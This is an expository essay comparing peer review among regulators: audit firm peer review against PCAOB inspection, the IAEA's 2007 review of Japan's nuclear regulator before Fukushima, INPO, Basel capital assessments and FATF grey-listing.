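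The PCAOB employs its own inspectors, and the audit firms have no say in who inspects them. Listed companies fund the PCAOB through a levy proportional to their market value, so the audit firms cannot cut off its funding as they did the Public Oversight Board's. The SEC appoints the PCAOB's members and approves its budget and rules.

In one respect the new system discloses less than the old one. The PCAOB publishes the serious faults it finds in particular audits, without naming the clients, but it does not give the firm an overall grade. The act also forbids it to publish criticism of a firm's quality control if the firm corrects the problem within 12 months.

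Peer review still covers the audits of private companies, and many firms that audit both private and listed companies undergo both peer review and PCAOB inspection. Some firms with listed clients left the AICPA's peer review programme after the PCAOB began work. Lennox and Pittman (2010), in *Auditing the auditors*, found that firms with poor peer reviews were more likely to leave.

### How clients reacted

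Clients would have had little reason to pay attention to the opinions if peer review had been a formality, so Hilary and Lennox counted how many listed clients each firm gained and lost in the 12 months after its opinion. They left out Andersen, whose review ended as the Enron scandal was unfolding. On average, the number of clients rose 3.5% at firms with a clean opinion, fell 0.3% at those with an unmodified opinion that disclosed weaknesses, and fell 6.8% at those with a modified or adverse opinion.

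Two further tests make it less likely that clients were simply leaving firms they already knew to be bad. The opinions had no significant link with client gains and losses in the year before publication. Clients also reacted to weaknesses they could not have seen for themselves, such as a firm's failure to keep a list of companies its staff must not invest in, but not to weaknesses they could have noticed.

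These results come mostly from small firms. Half of the firms had no more than 25 staff and one listed client, and three-quarters saw no net change in clients. Only 41 had a modified or adverse opinion. Surveys suggest that many clients ignored the opinions. In one that Hilary and Lennox cite, 28% of companies' audit committees had looked at them before choosing an auditor, though that may still be enough to affect a firm's business.

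Lennox and Pittman extended the data to 1,982 peer reviews and compared them with the PCAOB's first 545 reports, published from 2005 to 2007.

| Report | Number of reports | Firms that gained clients overall | Firms that lost clients overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review, clean | 1,018 | 16.6% | 8.0% |
| Peer review, unmodified with weaknesses | 900 | 18.1% | 15.1% |
| Peer review, modified or adverse | 64 | 6.2% | 26.6% |
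| PCAOB, no weaknesses | 248 | 21.4% | 10.9% |
| PCAOB, one weakness | 148 | 20.3% | 12.2% |
| PCAOB, several weaknesses | 149 | 32.2% | 34.2% |

After a bad peer review, about four times as many firms lost clients as gained them. After a PCAOB report that listed several weaknesses, the numbers of firms losing and gaining clients were almost equal. Both numbers were high partly because these were often big firms, whose client lists change more. The PCAOB examines more audits at big firms and so finds more weaknesses. It reported an average of 10.5 at firms with at least 100 listed clients, against 0.5 at firms with one. A client who only counted weaknesses would conclude that the biggest firms were the worst. Lennox and Pittman allowed for firm size and still found no significant link between the PCAOB's findings and later gains or losses of clients.

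They also found that, in the peer reviews, clients had cared mainly about the overall grade and the weaknesses in quality control, which the PCAOB does not normally publish. Clients paid less attention to faults in the audits themselves, which the PCAOB does publish.

Clients therefore seem to have learned less from the PCAOB's inspections than from peer reviews. But the PCAOB may have done more to improve the firms, in ways that counts of clients would not reveal. A firm can keep an embarrassing criticism secret by correcting the fault within a year, so it has a strong reason to correct it.

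### Did the opinions match the quality of the audits?

Clients may respond to an unreliable signal, so researchers also compared the opinions with evidence from outside the profession. Casterella, Jensen and Knechel (2009), in *Is Self-Regulated Peer Review Effective at Signaling Audit Quality?*, used private records from a company that insures audit firms against liability. Firms with more weaknesses in their peer reviews were more likely to face malpractice claims. Firms with unfavourable opinions also tended to have overworked staff and risky clients. A claim does not prove that an audit was bad, but insurers pay when audits go wrong and have no reason to make the reviewers look good.

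Hilary and Lennox also found that firms with clean peer review opinions were less likely to have clients whom the SEC had disciplined for misleading accounts. However, the SEC may have used the peer reviews to decide which audits to investigate, so its enforcement record may not be independent of them.

Gunny and Zhang reached a less favourable result in *PCAOB Inspection Reports and Audit Quality*, which examined the quality of the earnings figures that the firms' clients published. Where the PCAOB reported that a firm had let a client break accounting rules, the firm's clients tended to have lower-quality earnings. Peer reviews had no significant link with earnings quality. Part of the difference may be because peer reviewers concentrated on a firm's procedures, while PCAOB inspectors concentrated on its individual audits.

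The PCAOB evidently thought the peer reviews contained useful information, because it inspected the firms with the worst reviews first. Of the firms it inspected in 2004 that already had a peer review, 12% had received a modified or adverse opinion. The share fell to 3% in 2005 and to zero in the next two years. The inspectors also tended to report more weaknesses at firms that had done badly in peer review.

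### Friendly reviewers and local rivals

A firm that disliked its peer review opinion could hire a different reviewer next time. In the 907 cases where Lennox and Pittman could compare a firm's reviewer with the previous one, 18 of 26 firms (69%) changed reviewer after a modified or adverse opinion, compared with 283 of 881 (32%) after a better one. The first group is small, but the difference is far too large to be explained by chance. A reviewer who wanted to keep a client therefore had reason to hesitate before writing a severe opinion. The evidence that changing reviewer worked is weaker. Lennox and Pittman estimated that firms would have received worse opinions if they had made the opposite choice about changing reviewer, but this result was only marginally significant.

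Anantharaman (2012), in *Comparing self-regulation and statutory regulation*, compared each firm's peer review with its later PCAOB report. The peer review tended to be more favourable than the PCAOB's report when the firm had chosen its own reviewer, or when the reviewer was likely to know the firm through earlier dealings. Reviewers with relevant industry knowledge were less likely to be more favourable than the PCAOB, and reviewers from the same area as the firm tended to be harsher.

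Hilary and Lennox had also found that nearby reviewers were stricter, and attributed this to competition. A firm 30 miles away might win clients if its neighbour received a bad opinion, whereas one 500 miles away would gain nothing. Anantharaman attributes the strictness to local reviewers understanding the firm's work better. Both explanations may be right, but if rivalry made local reviewers strict, national regulators cannot expect the same benefit, because they seldom compete.

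Firms could also influence what a reviewer saw. Löhlein describes a survey in which almost half of the firms admitted working on the files chosen for review before handing them over. A fifth had been able to choose which audit was reviewed, and most of these had picked one unlikely to attract criticism.

### Useful rankings and a low bar

The evidence that peer reviews were informative is consistent with the evidence that they were lenient. Suppose that ten firms deserve marks from 1 to 10, that the pass mark is 5, and that every reviewer adds 3. A client who compares the marks can still find the best firm, but the firms that deserve 2, 3 and 4 now pass. Studies of clients' reactions test whether the ranking was useful, so they would not detect that reviewers were passing firms that should have failed.

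In practice some reviewers were more generous than others, which also made the ranking less reliable. But reviewers did report faults, and more than half of the firms in Hilary and Lennox's sample had at least one published weakness. Reviewers rarely failed a firm. They gave only 4% a modified or adverse opinion, although we do not know how many deserved one.

Hilary and Lennox read all the letters in which firms responded to their peer reviews and found none that disputed the findings. They took this as a sign that the weaknesses were real, but it may also mean that cautious reviewers left out anything the firm would have contested. By contrast, 86 firms in Lennox and Pittman's sample publicly disagreed with the PCAOB's findings.

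Leniency mattered most among the Big Five, which audited the largest companies and had few peers of their own size to choose from. The studies provide little evidence about these firms because they made up such a small part of the samples. The SEC's staff had looked into reviews of the Big Five before Enron collapsed. According to CNN/Money's *SEC cut accounting report* (2002), which drew on the Wall Street Journal, their unpublished report described major mistakes in those reviews that were often ignored in the final assessments. Work on the report stopped after Harvey Pitt became the SEC's chairman in August 2001. Pitt had been a lawyer for all five firms and for the AICPA, though there was no specific evidence that he had cancelled the report.

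### One step up

The PCAOB removed the reviewer's dependence on the firm under review, but its inspectors' judgement also needs checking. Löhlein cites cases in which inspectors missed the riskiest parts of an audit or drew wrong conclusions because they lacked experience in the field. In another study, most of the partners interviewed at large firms thought the inspectors understood their firms' methods less well than internal reviewers did. Partners have an interest in saying so, but the complaint fits the familiar trade-off between expertise and independence.

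Anantharaman found that the PCAOB's inspectors may have become more lenient over time. Firms inspected later tended to receive more favourable reports from the PCAOB than from their earlier peer reviewers. The PCAOB inspected weaker firms first, which could explain some of this pattern, but comparing each firm with its own peer review partly accounts for that difference. Because of this possible shift, PCAOB reports can't be assumed to be the true measure of an audit.

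Löhlein concludes that researchers have linked both peer review and public inspection with better audits, but have not settled which works better. The two are hard to compare because when Congress gave auditors a public inspector with its own funding and legal powers, it also introduced new rules for companies and reduced what clients could learn about a firm's quality control. Peer reviewers had also worked under some outside supervision, so the reform replaced weak supervisors with a stronger one rather than introducing supervision for the first time.

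The SEC now has to judge whether the PCAOB does its work well. The SEC had also supervised the Public Oversight Board for two decades, and its staff report on the Big Five led to no change. Congress supervises the SEC and can also reverse its own reform. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB and give its duties to the SEC, but the final law left that provision out.

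## Nuclear regulators and the review of Japan before Fukushima

Congress could create an inspector for American audit firms because they all worked under its laws, but no authority has that power over national nuclear regulators, which decide whether their own country's reactors are safe enough to run. They review one another through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an organisation of states linked to the United Nations. In June 2007 a team of them reviewed Japan's regulator. Less than four years later, a tsunami caused the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi power station. Because the accident was investigated, what the reviewers wrote about the regulator can be compared with what turned out to be wrong with it, which is rarely possible.

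### How a review mission works

The IAEA launched its Integrated Regulatory Review Service in 2006 by merging several older reviews. A government invites a mission and agrees its scope. The national regulator assesses itself against the IAEA's safety standards and sends the results to a team drawn mainly from other countries' regulators. The team questions officials, watches an inspection and writes a report. According to the IAEA, the report makes recommendations and suggestions, and identifies good practices that other countries could adopt.

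In 2010, a large mission of 20 experts spent two weeks at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). They made 2 recommendations and 20 suggestions and listed 25 good practices. A team of five experts came in 2014 to see what had changed. JAIF, the Japanese nuclear industry's association, says a follow-up normally comes after two to four years.

The IAEA cannot compel a host country to act on a review mission's advice, because each state keeps the final responsibility for safety on its territory. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007) describes a mission as "neither an inspection nor an audit" but a way for regulators to learn from one another.

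### Six days in Japan

The team reviewed the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), which belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. The ministry also promoted nuclear power through another agency. A separate Nuclear Safety Commission double-checked NISA's licensing work and wrote many of the safety guides.

Ten experts from nine countries worked in Japan from 25 to 30 June 2007, after a preparatory visit in February. André-Claude Lacoste, the head of the French regulator, led the team. France had received the first full mission of this kind the year before. Japan limited the review to the safety of nuclear power plants, excluding radiation protection. The review also did not cover emergency preparedness. The experts gave NISA their draft on Friday and discussed NISA's comments on Saturday, a few hours before the closing meeting.

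The reviewers listed 17 good practices, 10 recommendations and 18 suggestions. They found that Japan had a comprehensive legal framework and that its regulations and guides covered "all aspects of the safety for nuclear power plants". They judged NISA "effectively independent" of the agency that promoted nuclear energy, and suggested only that the law could express this more clearly. They also cited NISA's programme for managing its relations with industry and the public as best practice.

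### Faults that the visitors reported

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9 earthquake cut Fukushima Daiichi off from the electricity grid. The running reactors shut down automatically and emergency generators started. The first of several tsunami waves arrived about 46 minutes later. The plant's defences could withstand a wave of 5.7 metres, but the largest waves were more than 14 metres high, according to the IAEA's *The Great East Japan Earthquake Expert Mission* (2011). The flooding left the site with one working generator. The operators could not cool three of the reactors, whose fuel suffered severe damage. Explosions followed, and radioactive material escaped.

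About 180 experts from 42 countries contributed to the IAEA's main study of the accident, published in 2015. Its volume on safety, *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, traces what became of several findings from 2007.

| What the team found in 2007 | What it advised | Situation in March 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Operators prepared for severe accidents voluntarily | NISA should continue to develop a systematic approach to such accidents | Preparations were still voluntary and limited |
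| Operators reviewed each plant's safety every ten years but did not have to send NISA the results | Operators should report all their conclusions to NISA | They still did not have to |
| The law let inspectors work only at set times | Inspectors should be able to inspect at any time | A 2009 order had added some flexibility, but access was still restricted |
| The duties of NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission were entangled | NISA's role and the Commission's needed clarifying | The confusion remained |
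| NISA's staff changed jobs every two or three years | NISA should consider other patterns of rotation | Rotation still limited its expertise |

The voluntary preparations for severe accidents mattered most. In 1992 the Nuclear Safety Commission encouraged operators to prepare for accidents worse than their plants' designers had allowed for. It did not make this compulsory, because it considered such accidents so unlikely that they "could not occur from an engineering viewpoint". The calculations behind this confidence covered equipment failures and human errors within the plant, but not earthquakes or tsunamis. After the accident, the IAEA concluded that "no effective action was taken" on the 2007 team's advice about severe accidents.

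The peers could not enforce this advice, but they also gave it little weight. They made it a suggestion, not a recommendation, and by asking NISA to "continue" its work they implied that the work was well under way. They also named five high-priority subjects, including NISA's management system and its relations with industry, but not severe accidents. Even if the IAEA had been able to enforce every priority on that list, the operators' preparations for severe accidents would have stayed voluntary.

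A follow-up mission might have put pressure on NISA, but none had taken place by March 2011, almost four years after the original mission. The IAEA experts who visited Japan in May and June 2011 were still calling for one.

### The regulator's independence

The reviewers saw that NISA was part of the ministry but misjudged its independence. In 2011 the IAEA's experts wrote that NISA's independence was unclear in the response to the accident, and that the 2007 mission had already highlighted this. But the 2007 team had called NISA effectively independent and had asked only for clearer wording in the law, so the 2011 summary overstated the team's criticism. By 2015 the IAEA considered it evident "in retrospect" that NISA had lacked the necessary legal independence. The minister responsible for promoting nuclear energy had also been in charge of penalising operators who broke the rules.

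A commission set up by Japan's parliament, the Diet, was harsher, finding that NISA's relationship with the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which owned Fukushima Daiichi, amounted to regulatory capture, meaning the regulator served the company it was supposed to control. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*, the commission held 900 hours of hearings. Its ten members were two doctors, a seismologist, a chemist, two lawyers, a diplomat, a businessperson, a journalist and a local resident.

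The 2007 team also had ten outside experts, but they all came from nuclear regulators and had only six days. The Diet's commission had the further advantage of knowing that the plant had failed, and hindsight makes faults look more obvious than they were. Still, the 2007 team knew before the accident that NISA belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, since it described the arrangement.

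The reviewers may have been generous because they knew their hosts. Six of the nine countries that sent experts belonged, like Japan, to an association where the heads of nuclear regulators met every year. Kunihisa Soda, a member of the Nuclear Safety Commission who helped to receive the team, had presided over the 2005 international meeting where regulators discussed plans for the review service. The IAEA also had reasons to be tactful. It depended on invitations and, like NISA's ministry, promoted the technology that NISA regulated. Its statute gives it the aim to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy". None of this proves that anyone softened the report, and the team did criticise NISA on many points.

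### Faults that they did not see

The 2007 report does not mention tsunamis. TEPCO had obtained its original licence for Fukushima Daiichi on the assumption that no tsunami there would exceed 3.1 metres. It raised its estimate in 2002 and added some protection, but the regulator neither reviewed nor approved the new measures. In 2006 the Nuclear Safety Commission revised its guide on earthquakes, and NISA asked operators to reassess both earthquake and tsunami hazards. The guide contained no concrete criteria for tsunamis, and TEPCO had not finished its reassessment when the tsunami struck. The 2007 team had cited the work on new earthquake guides favourably as an example of how Japan was using information about risk.

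The mission was reviewing a regulator and could not be expected to recalculate the height of a wave in six days, but it could have asked how NISA would find out that a plant's assumptions were out of date and what it could do about it. NISA had no legal power to make operators bring existing plants up to new technical standards, and the ten-yearly safety reviews did not re-examine a plant's design or its exposure to natural hazards. Japan disclosed this in its 2010 report under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, explaining that its plants had been designed with large enough margins to make upgrades to existing plants unnecessary. Members of the convention question one another about their national reports, so other regulators could read about the gap before the accident.

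On 28 June 2007, part of the team watched an inspection at TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant. On 16 July, an earthquake shook the plant much harder than its designers had assumed. The earthquake was a warning from outside the regulatory community, but the team's report, issued in December, does not discuss it or address whether other Japanese plants were designed on similar assumptions.

Some of the blind spots may have been common to the whole profession. Several reactors failed at once at Fukushima Daiichi, and the IAEA's experts later advised checking whether the agency's own standards dealt adequately with sites that have several reactors. Reviewers who compared Japan with those standards would have missed anything the standards left out. According to World Nuclear News' *Complacency contributed to Fukushima accident, says Amano* (2015), Yukiya Amano, then head of the IAEA, blamed the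 accident largely on Japan's belief that its plants were safe. But he also wrote in an IAEA brochure about the study that some contributing factors "were not unique to Japan".

Other faults lay outside the agreed scope. According to the IAEA, NISA had rejected proposals to improve emergency plans for a major accident, partly because it had told citizens that no such accident would happen. The team was not reviewing emergency preparedness, so it had little chance of hearing about this.

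Even after the accident, the IAEA concluded that Japan had had the organisations and systems needed to meet its safety standards, but found weaknesses in how those organisations performed. A visiting team can check in a few days that a country has a regulator, an inspection programme and a set of guides. Finding out whether the regulator would confront a powerful company takes longer, and the people most likely to know may not tell foreign visitors. TEPCO's falsification of safety records first came to light in 2002 because employees had reported it.

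### A new regulator and the same advice

In September 2012 Japan replaced NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission with a single Nuclear Regulation Authority, outside the ministry that promoted nuclear power. New rules in 2013 required operators to protect plants against a tsunami larger than any on record and to prepare for severe accidents. Japan thus adopted much of what the peer reviewers had suggested in 2007, but only after the accident.

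The next full mission, in January 2016, was larger. The IAEA sent 19 experts from 17 countries and five of its own staff for nearly two weeks. The title pages of the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to Japan* (2016) show that the scope now included emergency preparedness. World Nuclear News' *IAEA praises reform of Japan's nuclear regulator* (2016) reports the team's conclusion that the new regulator had "demonstrated independence and transparency" but needed more technical competence. The team's leader, Philippe Jamet, had given the closing remarks in 2007 as an IAEA director and had been deputy leader of the experts who came in 2011. He knew what his colleagues had asked of Japan before, but he was also assessing the results of a process he had taken part in.

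The Nuclear Regulation Authority received 13 recommendations and 13 suggestions. Inspections were again a main concern, and the flexibility added in 2009 had evidently changed little. According to the news report *IAEA* (2016), Masakazu Shima, a Japanese regulator who assisted the team, said the 2007 mission had raised the same problem with inspections and Japan had never acted on it.

This time Japan acted on the advice. Parliament amended the law in 2017, and from April 2020 inspectors could move freely around nuclear plants and examine whatever they chose, almost 13 years after the first team recommended this. A follow-up mission in January 2020 found that Japan had strengthened its inspections. It also recommended further work on protecting workers from radiation and on the safe transport of radioactive material, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA notes strengthened safety inspections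 in Japan*.

The IAEA had no more power over Japan in 2016 than in 2007. But the 2016 team advised a regulator that wanted stronger inspections and a parliament that had seen the consequences of weak ones, and both knew that a follow-up was coming. Peer advice seems to help most when someone in the country under review already has a reason to use it.

In autumn 2024 the IAEA was itself reviewed, when a team spent ten days examining how it regulates radiation safety within its own organisation (World Nuclear News, *IAEA is subject of an IRRS review mission for first time*, 2024). The review did not cover whether the IAEA's missions to member states find the important faults, and nobody outside the system regularly checks this.

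### Hostages of each other

Companies that run nuclear plants also review one another, and in the United States they have put much stronger pressure on one another than the regulators' missions can. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted in March 1979, the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year to set standards and evaluate every plant. The political scientist Joseph Rees studied INPO in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994).

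Rees took his title from a belief common among the industry's executives that after another serious accident the public would turn against all nuclear plants, however well some companies ran theirs. A careful company's reactors, worth billions of dollars, were therefore only as secure as the worst-run plant in the country. American law adds a more direct cost by requiring the owners of all the other large reactors to contribute if the damage from an accident exceeds the plant owner's insurance.

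This common interest gave companies a reason to want strict reviews, and INPO had several ways to put pressure on those that did badly. Its teams, which include staff from other operators, visit each plant about every two years and score it from 1 to 5. Rees describes an annual meeting at which INPO's president showed the scores to the chief executives, exposing the head of a badly run company in front of his peers. The insurer that the companies jointly own required them to belong to INPO and considered its evaluations when setting premiums.

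These measures did not always work. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO's president then sent the company a scathing letter about its management, which helped to remove its two top executives soon afterwards. The peers' criticism led to a change of management only after the public regulator had acted.

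| | INPO's evaluations | The IAEA mission to Japan in 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides when a review takes place | INPO, on a regular cycle | The host government |
| Overall score | From 1 to 5 | None, and the report warns against comparing countries by their number of findings |
| People who can press for change | Chief executives of all the other operators | Whoever reads the report and takes an interest |
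| Financial consequence | Higher insurance premiums | None |
| Authority behind the reviewers | The NRC, which can close a plant | None |

INPO's effect on safety is hard to measure. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer at American reactors during the 1980s, but the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. INPO keeps its evaluations confidential, and Rees relied heavily on interviews with people in the industry, who had reason to think well of their own institution.

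Japanese operators had some of the same peer arrangements, but their regulator was weaker. They received information about incidents abroad from INPO and its international counterpart, the World Association of Nuclear Operators. In 2007 the IAEA's team noted with concern that neither NISA nor its technical support body could see this information. Operators could also invite the IAEA to review how they ran a plant. Between 1988 and 2009 they did so for Takahama, Hamaoka, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa and Mihama, but not for Fukushima Daiichi.

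National regulators are much less hostage to one another. After Fukushima, Germany, whose environment ministry had supplied one of the reviewers in 2007, took eight of its reactors out of service within days or months and decided to close the rest. The German companies that owned the reactors bore most of that loss, and the regulators kept their posts. NISA was abolished, but no foreign regulator was abolished for having called it effectively independent. An accident abroad may even bring a regulator more staff and wider powers, because voters want closer supervision.

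Regulators have more at stake when a foreign plant is near their own border, since radioactive material can blow across it. In 2016 the German government asked Belgium to shut down two reactors temporarily after inspectors found flaws in their pressure vessels, the steel containers that hold the fuel. One of the reactors was about 60 kilometres from the German city of Aachen. Belgium's regulator replied that the reactors met its safety requirements, and they kept running. Despite its strong interest in their safety, Germany had no insurer or common regulator to turn to.

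## Financial supervisors who grade one another's countries

Weak bank supervision in one country can harm its neighbours too, and so can banks that move criminals' money. Governments have responded with two systems of mutual assessment, which, unlike the nuclear missions, give formal grades. In one, bank supervisors check whether other countries' rules on bank capital match an agreed standard. A bad grade is embarrassing but carries no penalty. In the other, officials rate other countries' defences against money laundering, and a country that does badly may be put on a public list that banks worldwide consult.

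### Comparing rules line by line

A bank's capital is the money its owners lose before its depositors and other creditors lose anything. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, whose members are central banks and supervisors, sets minimum standards for bank capital. The current standards, Basel III, followed the financial crisis of 2007–2009. They take legal effect only when each member writes them into its own law, and a member may be tempted to write them loosely so that its banks can lend more with the same capital. Since 2012 the members have therefore assessed one another under the Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme.

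The Basel Committee's *Handbook for jurisdictional assessments* (2025) sets out the procedure. The Committee's secretary general chooses the team leader, and its secretariat chooses the other assessors from supervisors in other countries. The country under assessment first assesses itself, and it also agrees with the team leader on the scope, the timetable and a sample of banks.

Two assessors cover each part of the standard. One compares the domestic rules with the Basel text and flags anything that does not clearly comply. The other strikes out differences in wording that have no practical effect. The team then estimates how much each remaining gap changes the figures the sample banks report. A separate review team reads the draft, and the whole Committee adopts the report by consensus, recording any dissent in footnotes. The assessed member may comment at the Committee's meeting but takes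 no part in the decision. The Committee publishes the report with the member's reply.

The four grades depend on how much the gaps matter for financial stability and fair competition between banks. A country is compliant if the gaps have no impact, largely compliant if the impact is limited, partially non-compliant if it is significant, and non-compliant if it is severe. Stricter rules in one area cannot make up for gaps in another. Until 2025 the Committee called the third grade "materially non-compliant".

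### The European Union's bad grade

On 5 December 2014 the Basel Committee published *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the European Union* and *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the United States*. The totals come from these two reports.

| Grade | EU components | US components |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 8 | 7 |
| Largely compliant | 4 | 4 |
| Materially non-compliant | 1 | 2 |
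| Non-compliant | 1 | 0 |
| Overall grade | Materially non-compliant | Largely compliant |

Every other country assessed by then had received the top grade overall. *The European Union is the global laggard on Basel III*, an analysis from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, traced the EU's two worst grades to changes lawmakers had made to help governments and companies borrow.

The first change concerned risk weights. Supervisors divide a bank's capital by its loans and other assets, but they count safe assets at less than full value. Suppose a bank has €10 billion of capital, €80 billion of company loans that count in full and €20 billion of government bonds. Its capital ratio is 12.5% (10/80) if the bonds count for nothing and 11.9% (10/84) if they count at 20%. EU law gave banks more freedom than Basel III to count government debt at zero, and it also reduced the weight of loans to small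 and medium-sized firms. The second change exempted some derivatives contracts from a capital charge for the risk that the other party becomes less creditworthy.

Under a guideline in the current handbook, a country's overall grade should be at most one notch above its worst component. Both overall grades in 2014 were exactly one notch above the worst component, so the EU's exemption for derivatives may have lowered its overall grade by more than its eight perfect grades could offset.

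The EU's grade is evidence that reviewers of equal rank don't always go easy on one another. A team led by a Canadian supervisor gave a low grade to one of the most powerful members of the Committee. Five of the eight people on the team reviewing the United States came from the European Commission or authorities in EU countries, so the two sides could conceivably have traded lenient grades, but if anyone tried, the EU gained little from it.

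One change of grade may be a sign of leniency. In a preliminary report in 2012, assessors graded the EU's draft definition of capital materially non-compliant. Two years later they graded the same component largely compliant, although several of the departures from Basel III remained. Bruegel inferred that EU negotiators had persuaded the team, perhaps rightly, that these departures mattered less than it had first thought.

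The task also makes it easier for assessors to be strict. They compare one published text with another, so a patient outsider can repeat the comparison and would notice if they had ignored an obvious gap. An outsider cannot check a nuclear regulator's willingness to confront a powerful company in this way, because there is no such text to compare.

### What the grade changed

The European Commission welcomed the programme and defended the deviations. In its *Statement On Basel Regulatory Consistency Assessment Of Basel III implementation* (2014), it said that lawmakers had deliberately favoured small firms so that banks would keep lending to them. It argued that the assessors' method might exaggerate the gaps, and that all 20 banks in the sample held far more capital than the minimum even after correcting for those gaps. It added that the findings "may be taken into account" in later reviews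 of the law. Leaders of the main groups in the European Parliament called the Committee "a body that is working without legitimacy and without any transparency".

The Committee could not impose fines or withdraw membership rights. Within the EU, the European Banking Authority applied some pressure by proposing guidelines on how supervisors should treat the exempted derivatives risk. Corporate treasurers, whose companies benefited from the exemption, objected. *EACT Response to the European Bank Authority’s Consultation* (2016) reports their view that the authority's mandate was questionable and that its guidelines would partly remove the exemption. The assessors had criticised the EU's discount for loans to small firms, but EU lawmakers widened it in 2019.

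The programme has had more influence on countries that wanted a good grade. By the end of 2014, according to the Committee, many had amended their rules in response to findings. Corrections made during an assessment count towards the grade if the country completes them before a cut-off date, usually two and a half to three months before publication. Many of the top grades may therefore have gone to countries that quickly corrected faults the reviewers had found.

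A country that complies with the standard may still have weak banks. The assessors do not check whether supervisors enforce the rules or whether banks obey them. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank partly cover those questions in a separate programme. The assessors also do not evaluate the standard itself. The EU had promptly adopted the previous standard, Basel II, before the financial crisis revealed major flaws in it. Grading countries on how closely they followed Basel II would have rewarded them for adopting those flaws.

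The members finished assessing one another's rules on capital and liquidity in 2017 and completed a further round on stable funding and large exposures in 2025. Two new rounds began that year. One covers the leverage ratio, which compares a bank's capital with its total exposures without weighting them for risk. The Bank of Japan (2026) announced in October that the Basel Committee had published assessments from this round. The other round covers the revised risk weights. The Committee's *RCAP assessment schedule for member jurisdictions* (2025) puts the EU's next report on risk weights in the second quarter of 2029, more than 14 years after the last one.

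The Basel Committee reported that three-quarters of its members had published their final Basel III rules by 30 September 2026. Any member that has not published all the rules on risk weights by 1 January 2028 will automatically receive the lowest grade until it does. This spares other members the awkwardness of proposing the grade or voting for it.

### Laws and results

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body that sets standards for preventing money laundering, terrorist financing and payments for weapons of mass destruction. Its 40 members evaluate one another, and regional bodies evaluate most other countries in the same way.

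The assessors give two sets of ratings. For technical compliance, they compare a country's laws and institutions with FATF's 40 recommendations and rate the country compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant on each. For effectiveness, they judge whether the system achieves 11 outcomes and rate each as high, substantial, moderate or low, as MemberCheck's *FATF Mutual Evaluations* describes. A country can do well on the first set and badly on the second if it has an excellent law requiring banks to report suspicious transfers but its police don't read the reports.

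Panama shows how much the second set can matter. FATF removed it from the list of countries under increased monitoring in February 2016, when listing still depended on laws and institutions. Weeks later, journalists published the Panama Papers, leaked files from a Panamanian law firm that showed how its clients had hidden money abroad. A 2018 evaluation looked at effectiveness, and FATF put Panama back on the list in June 2019. *Financial Crime Country Lists in a Fragmenting World Order*, published by the British defence and security institute RUSI, says that several other countries returned in the same way. The Basel programme assesses only written rules, so it would miss a failure of this kind.

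According to FATF's *Mutual Evaluations*, the assessors draft a report after visiting the country. The country comments on the draft and meets the assessors face to face, and independent reviewers also read it, but the assessors alone decide the text and the proposed ratings. They then present the report to the plenary, a meeting of all the members held three times a year. The members debate it and can change a rating before they adopt the report.

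Experts who have seen the evidence write the ratings, but delegations that mostly have not seen it can overrule them. This can correct ratings from an unusually harsh or generous team. It also gives a country that failed to convince the experts a second chance to persuade governments, many of which want something from it or will one day have their own report before the plenary.

### A list without formal sanctions

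A country with poor enough ratings gets time to improve. If it does not, the members can place it on a list for increased monitoring, which bankers call the grey list, until it has corrected agreed weaknesses. A much shorter blacklist contains Iran, North Korea and Myanmar.

The grey list changes often. In June 2026 FATF added Bosnia and Herzegovina and Iraq and removed Algeria and Namibia (ANI, *FATF Updates High-Risk Jurisdictions List*, 2026). On 30 October it removed Bulgaria, Ivory Coast, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco. Vietnam stayed on the list, and FATF warned it about slow reform (Ghosh and Strohecker, *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*, 2026).

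FATF, like the Basel Committee, cannot punish anyone directly, so national authorities and banks impose the consequences. After the October meeting, the US Treasury's financial crimes unit told American financial institutions to consider FATF's position when reviewing their policies, as Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) reported. HM Treasury, Britain's finance ministry, issued similar guidance on extra checks in its *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026). Grey-listing does not forbid any payment, but a bank may decide that customers in a listed country are no longer worth the extra work. *Biases in National AML Risk Assessments* (2024) describes the extreme case, in which badly rated countries struggle to import food and medicine even when they can pay.

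| | Basel programme | FATF evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| What the assessors examine | Written rules on bank capital and liquidity | Laws, institutions and results |
| Who adopts the report | The Committee, without the assessed member | The plenary, which can change ratings |
| What follows a bad result | Publication and later follow-up | Publication and possible listing |
| Who makes it costly | Anyone who cares about the country's reputation | Banks, investors and foreign authorities |

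The nine countries that FATF listed, removed or warned in these two meetings all belonged to its regional bodies, and none was a member of FATF itself. FATF has also listed its own members, including Türkiye in 2021 and South Africa in 2023. Still, much of the pressure comes from a group of mostly large economies and falls on smaller ones outside it, and in those cases mutual evaluation starts to resemble hierarchical review.

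### How much does listing cost?

*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an IMF working paper, tries to measure how much gray-listing harms capital flows. Listed countries differ from others in their politics, debts and growth, and some of these differences would deter investors even without the listing. A researcher who omits an important difference will attribute its effect to the list, but including every possible difference may leave too little data to estimate anything.

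Kida and Paetzold used an algorithm to select, from a large set of country characteristics, those that best predicted capital inflows and those that best predicted listing. They then compared countries on and off the list, holding all the selected characteristics constant. Across 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017, they estimated that listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP.

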